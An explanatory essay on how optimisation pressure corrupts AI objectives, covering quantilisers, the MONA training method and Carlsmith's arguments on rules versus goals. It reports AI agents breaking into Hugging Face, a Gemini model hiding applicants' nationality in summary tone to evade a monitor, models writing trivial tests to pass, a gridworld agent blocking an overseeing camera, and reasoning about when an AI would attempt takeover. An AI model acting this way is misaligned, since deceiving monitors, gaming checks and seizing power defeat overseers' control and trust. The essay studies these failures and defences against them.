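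| Pressure from training | Plans over outcomes? | Likely failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | People overrate an output whose high score is partly luck | Picking the best of four programs from a language model |
| Strong | No | Outputs exploit the scorer's mistakes and eventually become useless | Nonsense that a reward model scores highly |
| Weak | Yes | The system skilfully pursues a badly stated goal | A trading agent that causes a market crash because its instructions mention only profit |
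| Strong | Yes | The system skilfully pursues something that training rewarded, and may hide it | The agents that broke into Hugging Face |

The trading agent is a hypothetical case from a paper by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Such an agent could be a language model that learned to plan by imitating people and was never trained to seek profit. If a prompt told it to make a profit, its own search would find the profitable actions that its operators forgot to rule out.

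Byrnes's objection that optimisation pressure isn't an outside force on an AI is good when the pressure comes from the AI's own planning. A trading agent that also cares about the people a crash would ruin doesn't want to find a plan that ruins them, however hard it looks for profit. The objection works less well for training, which acts on the model from outside and can change its goals.

Training and planning probably both contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, since an earlier intrusion had been rewarded in training and the agents then spent days planning. If the agents had goals of their own, the failure was also adversarial. Real systems don't divide neatly into planners and non-planners. Gemma planned on only some programming tasks, so one model can belong in different rows of the table at different times.

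### How "bad to lie" becomes "bad to get caught lying"

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that RL and planning turn innocent objectives into ruthless ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for whatever is most likely to make the human happy, which might mean forcibly drugging them. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

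This happens because developers can penalise only the lies they detect. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each lie and loses 10 for each lie detected. If the developers detect 20% of its lies, it loses an average of 2 points per lie, so it scores higher by being honest. If it gets better at hiding its lies and they detect only 5%, it loses an average of 0.5 points per lie and scores higher by lying. An agent that can predict which lies people will detect may not need many penalties to learn that only detected lies are penalised.

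Farquhar and colleagues produced something similar in an experiment with invented loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

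After ordinary RL, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, the summary for a Welsh applicant praised her very low debt-to-income ratio, while the one for an otherwise identical English applicant emphasized how little she had left to spend.

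The monitor may not have caused this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL began. So the experiment is good evidence that RL can produce a hidden strategy spread over two steps, but weaker evidence that punishing a model for what it reveals teaches it to conceal.

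### Choosing among ordinary actions

If hard searching makes a flawed objective dangerous, developers could build an AI that searches less hard. Taylor proposes the quantiliser, which starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well they seem to serve the objective, then picks one at random from the top few per cent.

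Sampling from the top 1% discards the other 99% of ordinary behaviour and makes each remaining action 100 times as likely. Expected harm can therefore rise at most a hundredfold, which happens if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If one ordinary trade in a billion would crash the market, a quantiliser causes a crash in at most one trade in ten million. A maximiser would cause one every time if crashing the market were the most profitable option.

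Best-of-100 selection has the same limit, because the winner can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 draws was. According to MIRI, quantilising is the best strategy for any given limit on this kind of harm. An AI told to aim for a result that is merely good enough might get that result by building a maximiser. Quantilising may avoid this problem, because if people hardly ever build maximisers, a quantiliser will hardly ever choose to.

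The hundredfold limit depends on the assumption that whatever the objective omits can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers cases where it can also be beneficial. If ordinary actions do a lot of unmeasured good and a lot of unmeasured harm, the two can cancel out on average, and a quantiliser might keep the harm while losing the good. Carey proves that if there is no limit on the unmeasured value in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

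Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an RL agent trained on that reward leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the fully optimised agents on all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantiliser using the top 1% of human demonstrations also did much better than imitating all of them, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and a pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, but the quantilisers there learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the ones in the theorem.

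The limit is much looser for long tasks. If an agent samples from the top 1% at each of ten steps, a particular ten-step plan can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as it would be if people were choosing. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps and finds that the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

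A quantiliser also can't do much that people never do. Sampling from the top 1% gives about 6.6 bits of selection, but the commenter on Arnold's post guessed that real tasks need at least 1,000. With 1,000 bits, the expected cost could rise by a factor of up to about 10³⁰¹.

A quantiliser benefits far more from starting with a capable imitator than from stricter selection. Byrnes guessed that a pretrained language model might find a certain difficult proof 0.1% of the time. If a proof checker ranked the answers, a quantiliser sampling from the top 0.1% would be right every time, and its expected harm would be at most a thousand times that of sampling from the model directly. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that an imitator can already do occasionally.

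### Rewarding only plans that people understand

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, limit planning by changing what training rewards. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary RL credits an action with its own reward and with the later rewards it leads to, so training can discover long strategies that nobody understands. MONA removes the later rewards and adds a judgement by an overseer:

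Ordinary RL: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer decides whether to approve an action by predicting how useful it will be, without seeing what happens. An agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand. The agent is not rewarded for setting up a trick that works five steps later unless the overseer thinks the first step is a good idea.

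In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the task well. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it received less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The overseer's scoring was the same in both cases and never penalised trivial tests. On the loan task, the model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

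The third experiment used a grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box is worth 1 point, and a camera ends the game when it detects the first one going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and gets points for both. The MONA agent never learned to do this. Adding errors to the overseer's approval made the fully short-sighted agent less reliable, but letting it look a few steps ahead could restore good performance without leading it to block the camera.

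These are small demonstrations, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. For the programming task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that RL would have something to improve.

The result also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a second, unchanging model, the agent's hidden use of nationality came back. The agent had learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that model.

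MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. The agent also has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer, so approval is still a proxy it can exploit. MONA removes only the incentive that RL creates, so a model that learned to scheme in some other way could go on scheming.

Some loss in performance is hard to avoid, because an agent trained this way can't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer would take for a mistake. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder until they saw how well it worked, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that current systems probably didn't need MONA and that developers should improve their monitoring first. The Hugging Face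 break-in, 18 months later, took many steps over several days, which is the kind of strategy MONA stops RL from rewarding.

### Fragile values and safe motivations

Both methods limit how well an AI can pursue its objective. Another approach lets it plan freely but gives it preferences about how it acts. Two essays by Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, help show what this would change. One examines the fear that slightly wrong values become worthless under extreme optimisation, and the other argues that a safe AI doesn't need values that could withstand such optimisation.

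In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for this claim is extremal Goodhart failure. If two similar sets of values stop agreeing in the unusual cases that extreme optimisation reaches, the best outcome under one set may be no better than a random outcome under the other.

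In the statistical models, falling back to average was a fairly mild catastrophe, because a program picked at random is usually harmless. It would be much worse with an AI that can rearrange the whole world, because the average outcome would then be a random arrangement of matter with no people in it.

Carlsmith points out that the same argument applies to people. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar brains and often similar habits of thought, yet at the extreme one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would leave it empty. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the outcome, almost nobody could trust anyone else, or even their own future self, with unlimited power. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. But he takes the argument as a reason to see alignment as partly a balance-of-power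 problem, since people with different values already live together by limiting what any one of them can do.

His other essay, from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that long-term goals must be exactly right if an AI optimises hard for them. He thinks that even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would probably take over the world to achieve them. So he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. Such AIs would not need long-term goals that people would be happy to see optimised to the extreme.

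Such an AI would judge actions directly, checking before it speaks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant telling five lies later, because it wouldn't be trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even its own lifetime total. The check would ignore the chance of getting caught, which is how a real preference for honesty differs from the one Byrnes expects RL to produce.

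Carlsmith compares judging actions to recognising pictures of cats. An image classifier can work well on new photographs even if its concept of a cat differs from ours, but the image it scores as most cat-like might look nothing like a cat. Pursuing a long-term goal resembles searching for that most cat-like image. Following a rule against lying is closer to sorting photographs, because an honest agent only has to reject lies and doesn't look for the most honest action. He therefore expects slightly wrong rules to do less damage than slightly wrong goals, though he presents this as an intuition and asks for more rigorous arguments.

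A planner that searches widely can still find harmful plans that a rule fails to block. Suppose an AI mistakes one harmful plan in a million for a harmless one. This hardly matters if it considers ten plans, but if it searches a billion harmful plans for the most profitable one, about a thousand will get past the rule. Carlsmith recognises this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and agrees that imprecise rules are dangerous when nothing else restrains a search for results. He thinks there is less danger if the AI seeks results only because someone told it to, since a faulty idea of following instructions might also weaken its pursuit of those results.

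The strength of the rule also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting more doesn't mean it will try to take over. Suppose an AI gains 10 points from a successful takeover and loses 50 from a failed one. It will try only if its chance of success is above 83%. If it also dislikes the attempt itself enough to subtract 15 points, it won't try even when success is certain. But too strong a dislike could make the AI so afraid of breaking the rule that it is useless.

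Fear of failure wouldn't hold back an AI that could take over easily, so whether it tried would depend on how much it disliked the attempt itself. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities people can still restrict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down power when they are smarter than people and nobody understands their motives. He was about to take a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, but says he speaks only for himself.

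### Whether developers would keep the limits

Pessimists reply that even if these limits work, they won't last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says there is a quadrillion-dollar market for AIs that can develop new sciences and industries as people have, so he expects developers to keep trying until someone builds one. If he is right that an AI can't do this by imitating people, a quantiliser that chooses among things people already do can't do it either. MONA has a similar problem if a task requires plans no overseer would approve in advance.

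Carlsmith expects companies to want AIs that pursue results over several years, and agrees that an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money. But he sees little commercial demand for AIs with goals that cover the entire future, which are very different from goals that last for years. Customers also want AIs that follow instructions, and those can include instructions to obey the law. He thinks AIs with short-term goals could still do a lot of useful work, such as monitoring other AIs or helping with alignment research.

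Some limits reduce an AI's usefulness more than others. Quantilisers and MONA become less useful as a task gets further from what people do or understand, so developers would be most tempted to drop them for the hardest tasks. A preference for honesty rules out only dishonest plans, so an AI with this preference could still invent a strategy as surprising as Move 37. Developers would face less competitive pressure to remove it, but they would first have to find a way to train it without rewarding lies that go undetected.
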